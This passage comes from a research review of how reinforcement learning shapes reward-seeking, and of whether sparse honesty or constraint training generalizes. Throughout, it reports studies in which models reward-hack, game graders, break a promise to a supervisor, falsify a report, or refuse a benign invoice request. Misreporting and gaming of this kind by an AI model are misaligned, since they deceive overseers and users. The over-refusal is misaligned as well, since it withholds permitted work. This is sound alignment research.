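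The researchers also tried the reverse of inoculation, strictly forbidding the model to hack while continuing to reward hacks. If disobedience made hacking more surprising, the effects of this training should have spread further. Hacking dropped briefly and then returned, with no broader misalignment. This is a weak test of the surprise explanation because the model was already hacking habitually when they introduced the ban.

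In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained the open model gpt-oss-20b on a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. The training used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning, with an AI judge scoring answers against the constitution. The trained versions hacked less than the original model on short text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note graded by the number of grateful phrases. But they hacked about as often as the original on a set of agentic coding tasks, so the rule had little effect there even before any training opposed it.

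The researchers then trained both kinds of model on hackable coding tasks, using some of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. On one set of coding problems that could be passed only by cheating, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The constitution-trained models also learned to hack, and rewarding them for following the constitution during the same training did not reduce their hacking. But on the text tasks, they still hacked less than the original model did after the same coding training.

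### Good examples in the wrong context

A model can also fail to tell two contexts apart. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models on behavior that was appropriate in one context, then tested them in another where it was not. For example, they trained a model to recommend keeping and sharing research data, then asked it about app users' private data.

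They used 1,000 training examples for each of three subjects and fine-tuned four small open models:

| Appropriate behavior in training | Test context | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29–51% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Users' private data | 0.2–2.4% | 12–31% |
| Describing dangerous acts, such as animals jumping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6–26% | 17–31% |

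Filtering the training data for bad examples would not have helped, because each example was acceptable in its own context. The damage appeared mostly when the test context matched the training context, so general safety tests barely detected it.

The researchers had written the test questions to resemble the training questions, which makes confusion more likely. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers attribute the effect to the models' internal representations of the training and test questions, which were very similar before fine-tuning, so training shifted both in similar directions. Reducing this similarity during fine-tuning lowered misalignment in most cases, although the models learned the training answers slightly less well.

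The number of safety examples poorly predicted whether they would help. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably prevent the privacy failures, but adding 50 good answers about users' private data brought the failures down to about their original rate. This suggests that a few examples may be enough to teach a rare rule if the developer knows where it is missing. But the experiment tested the model on more questions of the same kind, so it doesn't show that 50 examples create a general respect for privacy.

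### Rules learned in recognizable settings

Developers usually assemble fine-tuning data from separate datasets, each meant to teach a particular behavior. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models often tie the behavior to incidental features of the dataset. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers, apparently because those words suggested fraud.

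Murray and colleagues searched for such failures deliberately, so these cases don't show how often users encounter them. But the failures recurred when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled new answers, generally at rates in the tens of percent. In Tülu 3, an open model with public training data, they traced many failures to patterns in the supervised examples, and later reinforcement learning had not removed these failures.

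Suppose a company teaches honesty mostly in chat, while its coding tasks reward working code and ignore how the model reports its work. The chat format is then like the tone in the last row of the blocking table, because it predicts when honesty affects reward. An opportunity to mislead someone is like the light, because it occurs in both settings but affects reward only in chat. The model could learn to be reliably honest in chat and have little reason to be honest elsewhere. It could also use its beliefs about what the grader rewards, rather than the format, as a cue for when to be honest.

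More honesty training in chat would do little to fix this, because the model already predicts honest answers there. A few examples of honest reporting in coding tasks could change the model more, since they would contradict its predictions. Where constraint signals appear therefore matters at least as much as their share of the training mixture.

Outcome-seeking can also depend on context. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov trained hacked most when a task resembled their training or made the scoring obvious. In a maze task, they often didn't look for the file that calculated the score, which they could have exploited. So frequent outcome rewards don't automatically make a model seek outcomes in every context. The greater risk comes from where companies use these systems, because an AI agent's work looks much more like an outcome-rewarded coding task than like a chat about ethics. The cues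 that trigger outcome-seeking may therefore be present when the cues for honesty are absent.

### Testing whether a rule has become general

To find out whether a rule has become general, researchers need to separate the rule from its usual cues. They could give a model the same opportunity to lie in a chat and in an agentic task, and compare it with a copy that had no honesty training. One measure of generality would be

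generality = reduction in lying without the cue / reduction in lying with the cue

Suppose the copy without honesty training lies 40% of the time in both settings, while the trained model lies 2% of the time in chat and 30% in agentic tasks. Training has reduced lying by 38 points in chat, where the cue is present, and by 10 points in agentic tasks, where it is absent, so generality is 10/38, or about 0.26. A value near 1 across many unfamiliar settings would be good evidence of a general rule. The safety training in the Anthropic study removed all the misalignment in chat but as little as 30% of it on some agentic tests, so its generality by the same measure was as low as 0.3.

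Researchers need to compare the trained model with an untrained copy, because a model that was already honest can pass the test without having learned anything from the honesty training. They also need cases where the usual cue is present but the rule doesn't apply. For example, a model that refuses to write invoice software is responding to the cue rather than to the reason for the rule.

It is hard to know which cues to remove. Dubiński and colleagues found triggers that would have been hard to guess, including instructions with the opposite meaning. One safeguard is to choose a whole type of task before training begins and leave it out of the honesty training. If the training reduces lying on those tasks about as much as on the tasks it covered, the model is probably not relying on cues that the covered tasks share. Researchers could then use an automated search like the one Murray and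 colleagues used to look for exceptions they did not anticipate.

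## How often training tells two goals apart, and across how many tasks

A cue can stand in for a rule because both lead to the same behavior in nearly every training example. Two goals can coincide in the same way, and then every reward for one is also a reward for the other, however many rewards there are. Rewards can favor one goal over the other only in distinguishing cases, where the two lead to different behavior.

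### When two goals earn the same reward

Without distinguishing cases, the result depends on where the model started. The research group Geodesic explains why in a 2026 post, *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*. In its simplest model, each behavior has a score that sets its probability, and reinforcement learning changes the score in proportion to

probability of the behavior × (its reward − average reward)

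Two behaviors with equal rewards have the same second factor, so the one that the model already tries more often gets the larger push.

Suppose a model at first completes 30% of tasks in order to help and 20% in order to score well, and fails the other 50%. Success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0. When the success rate reaches 99%, the formula gives 82% for helping and 17% for scoring well. At 99.9%, the shares are 93% and 7%. Swapping the two starting shares also swaps the final shares, but the success rate follows the same curve, so a developer could not tell from it which motive had become more common.

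*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proved that the initial lead always keeps growing in a model of this kind. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds the same winner-take-all result for updates like those in GRPO, as long as the grader is more likely to reward good attempts than bad ones. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a small penalty for moving away from the original model, equally successful strategies instead keep their original proportions, so the split would end at 60% to 40%. Chance also matters, because a real training step uses a limited number of attempts. In Geodesic's simulations, runs that began with an even split could end up on either side.

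Barzdukas and colleagues also built a language model to show that when training favors one goal, it can strengthen behavior it never rewarded. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as one of two characters. Alice answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while Bob does the reverse. The questions are identical apart from the label. Reinforcement learning on A questions raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero. The reward favored Alice because she answers A questions, and this also made the model refuse B questions, as she does. The researchers had built both characters into the model, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

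When training rewards two goals equally, availability can also affect which one an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a colored shape in a maze, such as a red cross, so going to the red object and going to the cross always earned the same reward. They then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Shape usually mattered more than color, with the cross having the strongest effect and black the weakest.

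The simplest version of the formula divides a goal's value among its features in proportion to the square of each one's salience. If shape is twice as salient as color, an agent trained on a red cross assigns 0.8 of the goal's value to the cross and 0.2 to red. If it then trains on a red ring, red already supplies 0.2, so the remaining 0.8 is split four to one between the ring and red. This gives the ring 0.64 and raises red to 0.36. The cross keeps its 0.8, so a red cross is now worth 1.16 and a red ring 1.00. The agent still prefers the red cross because no maze in the later training made it choose between a ring and a cross.

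Brown and Young trained 96 agents in two stages and found that earlier values persisted, and that a repeated feature grew stronger and held back the new one. But a version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

### Shared successes cancel out

Cheng and colleagues also worked out which strategy carries over to a new task when training covers many tasks. For each strategy they calculate

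support = sum of the new task's similarity to each training task on which the strategy works

As training gets longer and the penalty for change approaches zero, the model comes to use only the strategy with the most support, and its original preferences decide any ties. This looks like a mathematical form of the frequency-gap argument, since a strategy that works on more tasks wins. But tasks on which both strategies work add the same amount to each, so they can't affect which one is ahead.

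Suppose 1,000 training tasks are all equally similar to the new task. Honest work solves 900 of them, while cheating passes the tests on all 1,000. Cheating wins because of the 100 tasks that honest work cannot solve. Now suppose the grader catches cheating on 150 of the tasks that honest work can solve. Cheating is then rewarded on 850 tasks and honest work on 900, so honest work wins. Both strategies are rewarded on the other 750 tasks, so those tasks don't affect which one wins, although they supply most of the rewards.

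Counting all outcome rewards therefore greatly overstates the pressure to put outcomes ahead of rules. That pressure comes from tasks where breaking a rule scores better than keeping it, including tasks that are too hard to solve honestly. In an example from Geodesic's post, a model can faithfully complete 80% of tasks, but hacking always works. If the model rarely hacks at the start, it learns the faithful approach first, then switches to hacking with enough further training.

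The theorem of Cheng and colleagues assumes that the model's internal representations stay fixed and that different training tasks have no representations in common. It also implies that one extra task could completely reverse the result, which is implausible. In their experiments, the starting model made a large difference. When they trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, on many other kinds of task one model improved while the other got worse.

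### How many distinguishing cases are enough?

In practice, training may stop before a few distinguishing cases have had much effect. A well-known example of a model learning the wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right end. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Placing the coin elsewhere in 2% of the training levels was enough to prevent this, but Langosco and colleagues did not try smaller shares.

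Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested shares from 0.001% to 10% in three mazes. They call the share of distinguishing levels *α*. Their agent is a mouse, and in most levels an unintended goal leads to the same behavior as the intended one. When the researchers sampled training levels at random, the mouse learned the unintended goal unless *α* was high enough:

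| Maze | Intended goal | Unintended goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese away from the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Many keys, few chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mouse still navigated the maze well, but it went to the wrong place or wasted time on keys it didn't need.

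A small share of distinguishing levels has little effect because pursuing the wrong goal loses so little reward. If 1% of levels are distinguishing and the reward for each level is at most 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 per level on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can settle on the wrong goal whenever *α* is no larger than the shortfall in average reward that the training process allows. The proof shows only that this failure is possible. Whether it happens also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn, and the two cheese mazes required very different shares of distinguishing levels even though the intended goal was the same. Training for much longer made the mouse slightly more robust in the dish maze.

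In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the 2% of contrary examples that overturned the trading charter had a much larger effect than a 1% share did in two of these mazes. The language model had learned about both the charter and profit before fine-tuning, so the examples only had to change which one it followed, whereas the mouse had to learn its goal from the mazes alone. A few distinguishing cases may therefore be enough to change which goal a language model follows if it already represents both clearly.

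### Choosing training levels by regret

A trainer can make distinguishing cases more frequent without knowing in advance what the wrong goal will be. The method of Abdel Sadek and colleagues uses regret:

regret = best reward achievable in a level − reward the agent actually gets

Regret is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent gets. A mouse that runs to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and a regret of about 1 when it is elsewhere. Low reward would be a worse guide to which levels to train on, because some levels are impossible to solve. An impossible level gives zero reward but also zero regret, so a trainer that picks high-regret levels doesn't waste time on it.

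Suppose the trainer generates 1,000 levels, ten of which have the cheese outside the corner. With random sampling, those ten distinguishing levels make up 1% of training. If the trainer keeps the 100 levels with the highest regret and trains on them, the ten make up 10%. After ten such batches, distinguishing levels could fill all 100 places. Once the mouse learns to find the cheese, its regret on these levels falls and other levels can replace them.

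The method trains more often on levels where the failure is larger. This avoids GRPO's limit on large penalties, because a level with high regret recurs, with new attempts each time.

In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried trained the mouse to reach the cheese at an *α* of 1%, where random sampling failed. The most robust method also made small random edits to levels with high regret, producing many similar ones. When the researchers gave it the exact best reward for each level, it worked in all three mazes at every nonzero *α* they tested, down to 0.001%. These edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could, the method sometimes worked even when none of the original levels were distinguishing.

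However, a trainer usually doesn't know the best achievable reward, so the researchers also tried estimating it from the highest reward the agent had earned in a level. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so the agent rarely got a high reward by chance, and the estimate understated its failures.

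The same problem could arise with rules. Suppose a model regularly claims success on tasks it could not finish. If admitting failure would earn more reward but the model never tries it, regret estimated from the model's own best score will be zero. If the grader believes the false claim, even an exact calculation of regret will give zero, because the false claim already gets the highest available reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume both that a trainer can create distinguishing situations and that the reward is correct in them. To teach honesty using regret, a company would need a grader it could trust on the tasks where the model has the strongest incentive to be dishonest.

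### A general pattern against many local skills

Training on many tasks could favor outcome-seeking even when each task also has its own successful habits. A 2026 post, *Physics of RL*, makes the strongest mathematical case for this. It classes an attempt as reward-seeking if the model reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning. It treats every other attempt as relying on a local skill, a set of habits suited to one environment (a type of task with its own grader). The post analyzes when training will make reward-seeking the usual approach, even though local skills could also earn full reward.

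Let *p* be the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, *s* the average reward of such attempts, and *q* the average reward of the others. Then

average reward = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*q*

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1. The model describes each by its log-odds, which for *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In a single environment, gradient ascent on the average reward changes the log-odds at these rates:

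rate for *p* = *a* × *p*(1 − *p*)(*s* − *q*)

rate for *s* = *b* × *p* × *s*(1 − *s*)

rate for *q* = *d* × (1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*)

The difference *s* − *q* is the skill gap. When it is positive, reward-seeking attempts score better and become more common. The constants *a*, *b* and *d*, called learnabilities, set how fast each quantity can change. Each skill also improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. Reward-seeking can therefore win in one environment because it starts better and the local skill improves slowly. It can also win without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it fast enough.

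Transfer is how much a change learned in one environment carries over to another. Suppose *N* environments are all alike, and each passes on a fraction *c* of what the model learns there to every other environment. Each learnability then becomes

effective learnability = learnability × (1 + (*N* − 1)*c*)

The value of *c* can differ for *p*, *s* and *q*. If reward-seeking transfers and local skills do not, adding environments makes reward-seeking grow faster, while each local skill improves at the same rate as before.

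### A worked case

The effect is easiest to calculate if reward-seeking attempts always succeed (*s* = 1). In this example, local attempts start with a 20% success rate, *a* and *d* are both 1, the tendency toward reward-seeking transfers with *c* = 0.1, and local skills don't transfer.

Reward-seeking begins slowly because a rare pattern seldom gets reinforced. While *p* is small, the quantity 1/*p* falls at a rate of about

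(1 + 0.1(*N* − 1)) × (1 − *q*)

The local skill is improving at the same time, which shrinks the factor 1 − *q*. Added up over the time it takes *q* to rise from 20% to 99%, that factor comes to about 10. For reward-seeking to take over before then, its starting value of 1/*p* must be less than roughly ten times the effective learnability. The full equations give these thresholds:

| Starting probability of reward-seeking | Environments needed for it to take over |
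|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 94 |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 |

*Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. When starting probabilities are low, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments. The change around the threshold is abrupt. With a starting probability of 0.1%, reward-seeking in a single environment is still at about 0.1% when local attempts reach a 99% success rate. In 500 environments, it has only doubled to 0.2%. In 2,000 environments, it makes up half of all attempts by the time local attempts succeed 58% of the time, and it soon replaces almost all local attempts.

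Doubling the number of attempts in every environment speeds up the learning of reward-seeking and local skills equally, so training reaches the same point in half as many steps. But adding new environments changes the balance between the two. A developer who reuses a few coding environments millions of times may therefore strengthen local skills without making a general drive toward reward any more likely.

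The difference in transfer is just as important. If local skills transferred as well as reward-seeking, extra environments would speed up both equally and the threshold would never be reached. Even if local skills transferred only half as well, reward-seeking could gain at most a twofold advantage in effective learnability, and starting from 0.1%, it needs about a hundredfold advantage. A smaller skill gap would raise the threshold further.

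*Physics of RL* also simulates environments that differ, with stronger transfer between similar ones. The threshold again followed a nearly straight line, with a similar slope across three arrangements of the environments. The slope is more meaningful than the number of environments, because the post adjusted the distances between environments to bring the thresholds into a convenient range. It therefore gives no estimate of how many environments a real company would need.

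### What the model leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that transfer adds up without limit. In the worked case, 1,000 environments contribute a hundred times as much to reward-seeking as one does alone. Real environments overlap, so a model may learn little from the hundredth coding environment that it did not learn from the first 99. If the combined contribution grew only with the square root of the number of other environments, a pattern that starts at 0.1% would need about a million environments instead of 1,000.

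The assumption that reward-seeking attempts start with an advantage also matters. If they score worse than ordinary ones at first, the same transfer makes them disappear faster. Thinking about the grader might well distract the model on an easy task, and is more likely to help when the instructions are vague or the grader accepts a shortcut. Dividing attempts into two kinds is also crude, since a model can use a local skill and think about reward in the same attempt. *Physics of RL* acknowledges this and suggests that reward-seeking would win more easily if it could draw on local skills.

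In the comments, one reader also objected that the model needs a penalty for acquiring skills. If one general pattern could replace many separate skills, training might favor it however rare it was at the start, because maintaining it would incur a smaller penalty. But if reward-seeking still needed the local skill in every environment, it would add to the penalty without replacing anything, and training should favor the local skill alone.

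The same reader pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, yet nobody would call it reward-seeking. A reply agreed that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want are general in this way. The equations give an advantage to any useful pattern that transfers, whether or not it is a motive. Another reader thought the model captured the main dynamics well, but suggested that drives specific to one context might make the best strategies there easier to notice and learn. Local skills would then have higher learnability than the worked case assumes.

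In a third exchange, about what reward-seeking means, a reader asked whether the post was distinguishing an AI that takes control of its own reward signal from one that either games a badly specified reward or behaves as intended. The author said no, and defined a reward-seeker as an AI that thinks about the grading process and optimizes for it. Such an AI might behave terribly in new situations, or it might behave perfectly well, for instance by asking what a good grader would reward there. The reader objected that this definition mixes up planning ahead with treating the grading process as something to manipulate. Under the author's definition, even if diverse training does produce reward-seeking, the model alone gives no reason to expect a reward-seeker to break rules.

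*Physics of RL* proposes testing the equations on small language models. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about reward some of the time, in environments where doing so helps. They would then run reinforcement learning on each environment separately and on several together. If the theory is right, reward-seeking should be able to start at a lower probability and still take over when there are more environments. The post notes that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged in real training, but researchers could not measure the skill gap, learnability and transfer separately from a single real run.

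### Breadth works for rules too

Experiments on capability support the idea that breadth and count have different effects. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, at all three model sizes tested, performance improved most steeply with more environments, less with more tasks per environment, and least with more attempts at the same tasks. When there were few environments, extra tasks barely improved performance. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), agents that first trained on more varied tasks did better on later ones. But these experiments measured how well skills carried over, and an agent can become more skilled in new environments without acquiring a new goal.

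The equations of *Physics of RL* also apply to rules. Let *p* now be the probability that a model asks whether its report would mislead anyone, and let the local skills be narrow habits, such as never claiming to have run a test that it skipped. In environments that reward honest reports, asking this question helps the model avoid kinds of dishonesty that its narrow habits don't cover. If asking it transfers between tasks as well as reward-seeking does, it benefits from training across more tasks in the same way.

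With the numbers from the worked case, suppose outcome rewards appear in 2,000 environments, honesty checks appear in 500 of them, and both general patterns start at a probability of 0.1%. As the frequency-gap argument predicts, reward-seeking passes its threshold of about 1,000 environments and takes over, while the honesty pattern stays near 0.2% and the model relies on narrow habits. If the developer checks honesty in all 2,000 environments, both patterns take over. Both can also take over with only 500 honesty checks if earlier training has raised the honesty pattern's starting probability to 1%, because it then needs just 94 environments. Pretraining on documents about honest AI systems could make up for a shortage of later checks in this way.

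An environment without honesty checks works against honesty only if honesty lowers the reward there, which makes the skill gap negative. If an honest report earns the same reward as a dishonest one, the gap is zero and the environment contributes nothing. Suppose honesty raises the average reward by 0.4 in 500 environments, lowers it by 0.1 in another 500 and makes no difference in the remaining 1,000. The gains add up to 200 and the losses to 50, so the net effect still favors honesty. To predict the result, a developer would need to know how often honesty changes the reward and by how much, as well as how many environments reward success.

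Training on more environments also doesn't favor either of two goals as general as "score well" and "do what the developers want", because it would strengthen both. Which goal the model learns then depends on their starting probabilities and on the cases where a high score conflicts with what the developers want, such as a test the model can pass by cheating. Adding more such environments makes the problem worse if the grader rewards cheating, but even a frequent outcome reward can teach the model to do what the developers want if the grader penalizes it.

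## Sparse constraint training beside frequent outcome rewards

Most of the results so far come from small networks, supervised fine-tuning or equations. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested sparse constraint signals in something close to a company's real training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, they replaced 5% of a language model's reinforcement-learning mixture with conversations in which good conduct was rewarded. They compared it with a baseline that started from the same point and used the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone.

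### A twentieth of the mixture

A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and 12 subject areas, including health, law and engineering. Each conversation puts a trait under pressure. In one, a director wants the status lights on 620 warehouse robots to look brighter for a visit in 50 minutes, but changing them requires a firmware update while most of the robots are working. Responses score higher if they propose a workaround or a small, reversible update and plainly state the remaining risk. The reward is a constraint signal because it depends on how the model handles the request.

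On new conversations of the same kind, the trained model scored 0.607 and the baseline 0.406. The researchers also ran 53 evaluations built by other teams or projects, covering deception, reward hacking, safety and health. The trained model did better on 44, and its average over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. After a correction for multiple comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant. One of the tests the trained model improved on measures deceptive use of software tools, which the new data did not specifically target.

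The improvement also extended to other subjects. In one run, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. On coding problems that encourage cheating, it scored 0.400 for avoiding reward hacking, versus 0.136 for the baseline. Another run excluded health and science, and the model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations.

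So a constraint signal can spread widely even when it makes up a small share of the mixture and covers only one subject. This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the frequency-gap argument. But Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only a 5% share with the baseline, so their result can't show whether 0.5% would have done as well or 50% much better. The standard mixture may also have contained constraint signals, which would put the true share above 5%.

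### Was it the reward?

The most informative control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The number, share and breadth of conversations were the same in both runs, so the difference came from what the grader rewarded.

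A model could also score well on safety tests by refusing more requests. The trained model did refuse more often, in 23.9% of answers on the alignment evaluations compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. But on questions that neither model refused, the trained model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations.

It is harder to rule out that the model recognizes tests and behaves well only while they last. The trained model did better on 14 of the 16 evaluations that used real production data, but its average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points. Some of the larger gains on other evaluations may therefore depend on the tests being artificial. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out this explanation.

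The new data did not make the model less capable. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, compared with 23.4% for the baseline. Conversations about good conduct seem unlikely to improve programming that much, so the two runs may have differed in some accidental way. The published error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between repeated runs. But luck is less likely to explain the main result, because the run with the helpfulness reward stayed close to the baseline.

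Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that their evaluations may be closer to the training data than they look. A test of deception in a model's written reasoning and a test of cheating on code could both depend on one tendency toward honesty. Across a range of OpenAI models, scores on different alignment evaluations had a weak positive correlation, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. If one tendency influences many of the tests, that would help explain the result without weakening it, since a tendency that affects chat, code and tool use is a general disposition.

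### Resistance to later pressure

A general disposition could still be easy to override. To test this, the researchers began health conversations with instructions to act as a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five evaluations fell by almost two-thirds, from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell by about a quarter, from 0.455 to 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, which suggests that the training had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

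They also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, the kind of data that often causes emergent misalignment. The trained model's score on HealthBench, a medical test graded with criteria written by physicians, fell by 0.31, and the comparison model's fell by 0.35. On a set of general alignment questions, the trained model's score fell by only 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46.

That comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning. Khursheed and colleagues later described it as compute-matched, but only the prompting test used the compute-matched baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues note in their summary that the fine-tuning test does not separate the effect of the trait data from the effect of ordinary reinforcement learning. They call for longer fine-tuning runs, stronger prompt attacks and tests on other model families.

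### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Another claim in the frequency-gap argument is that frequent outcome rewards leave a general disposition behind. This is hard to test because a model disposed to seek a high score and a model disposed to do what its developers intended behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which behavior depends on those beliefs, whether or not the model mentions the grader in its reasoning.

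Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because models may suspect a test. The researchers instead fine-tuned each model on roughly 9,000 artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. Half described what the grader rewards, and half described what someone else prefers. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy of the model trained on documents that reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers calculated

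grader gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Including a second party was essential. In early trials with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would want to follow the law, so it used comprehensions. The same inference could make a model that only wants to please users look like a reward-seeker.

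The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a difference in percentages has little room to grow near 0% or 100%. Changes from 46% to 54% and from 90% to 98% are both eight percentage points, but the first is 0.3 in log-odds and the second is 1.7.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three harmless coding habits, both directions of preference, and the six pairings of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three other parties. Pairings without the grader changed little, so later checkpoints were not just more responsive to any stated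 preference. The growth was clear in short Python tasks and in a test about keeping a promise, but smaller and partly uncertain in two other evaluations.

### Keeping a promise

Preferring one kind of loop to another harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the test with honesty. One set of documents taught that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with the log-odds calculated from those rates:

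| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a regulatory report, gave the same pattern.

Even without any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. The belief that the grader wants the task finished therefore made little difference, perhaps because the model already assumed something like it. The opposite belief made the late checkpoint mostly honest, and more honest than the early checkpoint was with the same belief.

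This supports part of the frequency-gap argument. Capabilities training without safety training strengthened a tendency that affected several kinds of task and could override an explicit promise. But the tendency was to follow the grader, which is not always the same as completing the task. A model with this tendency might respond strongly to a few honesty checks if they led it to believe that graders generally reward honesty. Where it believed that nobody was checking, even frequent checks elsewhere might not affect its behavior.

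The o3 run also doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. Over a single run, the total number of rewards grows even if their share of the mixture stays the same, and the model becomes more capable at the same time. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might just absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and judged neither explanation adequate. The experiment had no parallel run with constraint signals mixed in, so it can't show what difference those signals would have made.

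### Checking the measure

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version favored the party it had been trained to please. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between the grader and users was 81 points. On the other three evaluations, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to the original model's leaning toward the grader and to weak training of the user-pleasing version.

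They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to reward hack, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5. Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two open models. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points in the gpt-oss-120b model and from 2 to 15 in the Kimi K2.5 model. Redwood had independently formed the impression that the gpt-oss-120b model had internalized its training more. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned the models' particular hacks, so the models had apparently learned something about graders in general.

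A small gap is harder to interpret than a large one because it could mean either that a model does not seek reward or only that it failed to recall the documents at the right moment, which happened more often in complex tasks. The evidence for growth comes from one training run and mostly short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents could also have changed the models in other ways, although the documents described preferences and never showed a model acting on them.

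### When the reward pays for breaking a rule

Jagadeesh and colleagues added a rule without deliberately rewarding violations of it. Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded breaking the rules, using the constitution-trained versions of gpt-oss-20b described earlier. Their constitution contained rules to avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. It also included preferences for America and for six particular cheeses, chosen because the original model had neither preference, which made it easy to see whether training had instilled them.

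In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded models for answering harmful requests written in a particular style and penalized them for answering the same requests written plainly. By halfway through training, the original model's rate of harmful answers to new requests in the rewarded style had risen from 8% to 82%. The constitution-trained models had reached 60% by then, and by the end their rate was about the same as the original model's.

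Even the delay may not reflect much resistance. Before this training, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of such requests, so they started from a lower rate than the original model. The original's rise from 8% to 82% is about 3.9 in log-odds, while a rise from 1.4% to 60% is about 4.7, so by this measure the constitution-trained models changed at least as fast. A version trained on a constitution without the rule against harm was slowed about as much, so the rule itself can't explain the delay.

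The researchers then rewarded compliance with the constitution on other prompts during the same training. This slowed the change further, but the rate of harmful answers still reached 65% by the end.

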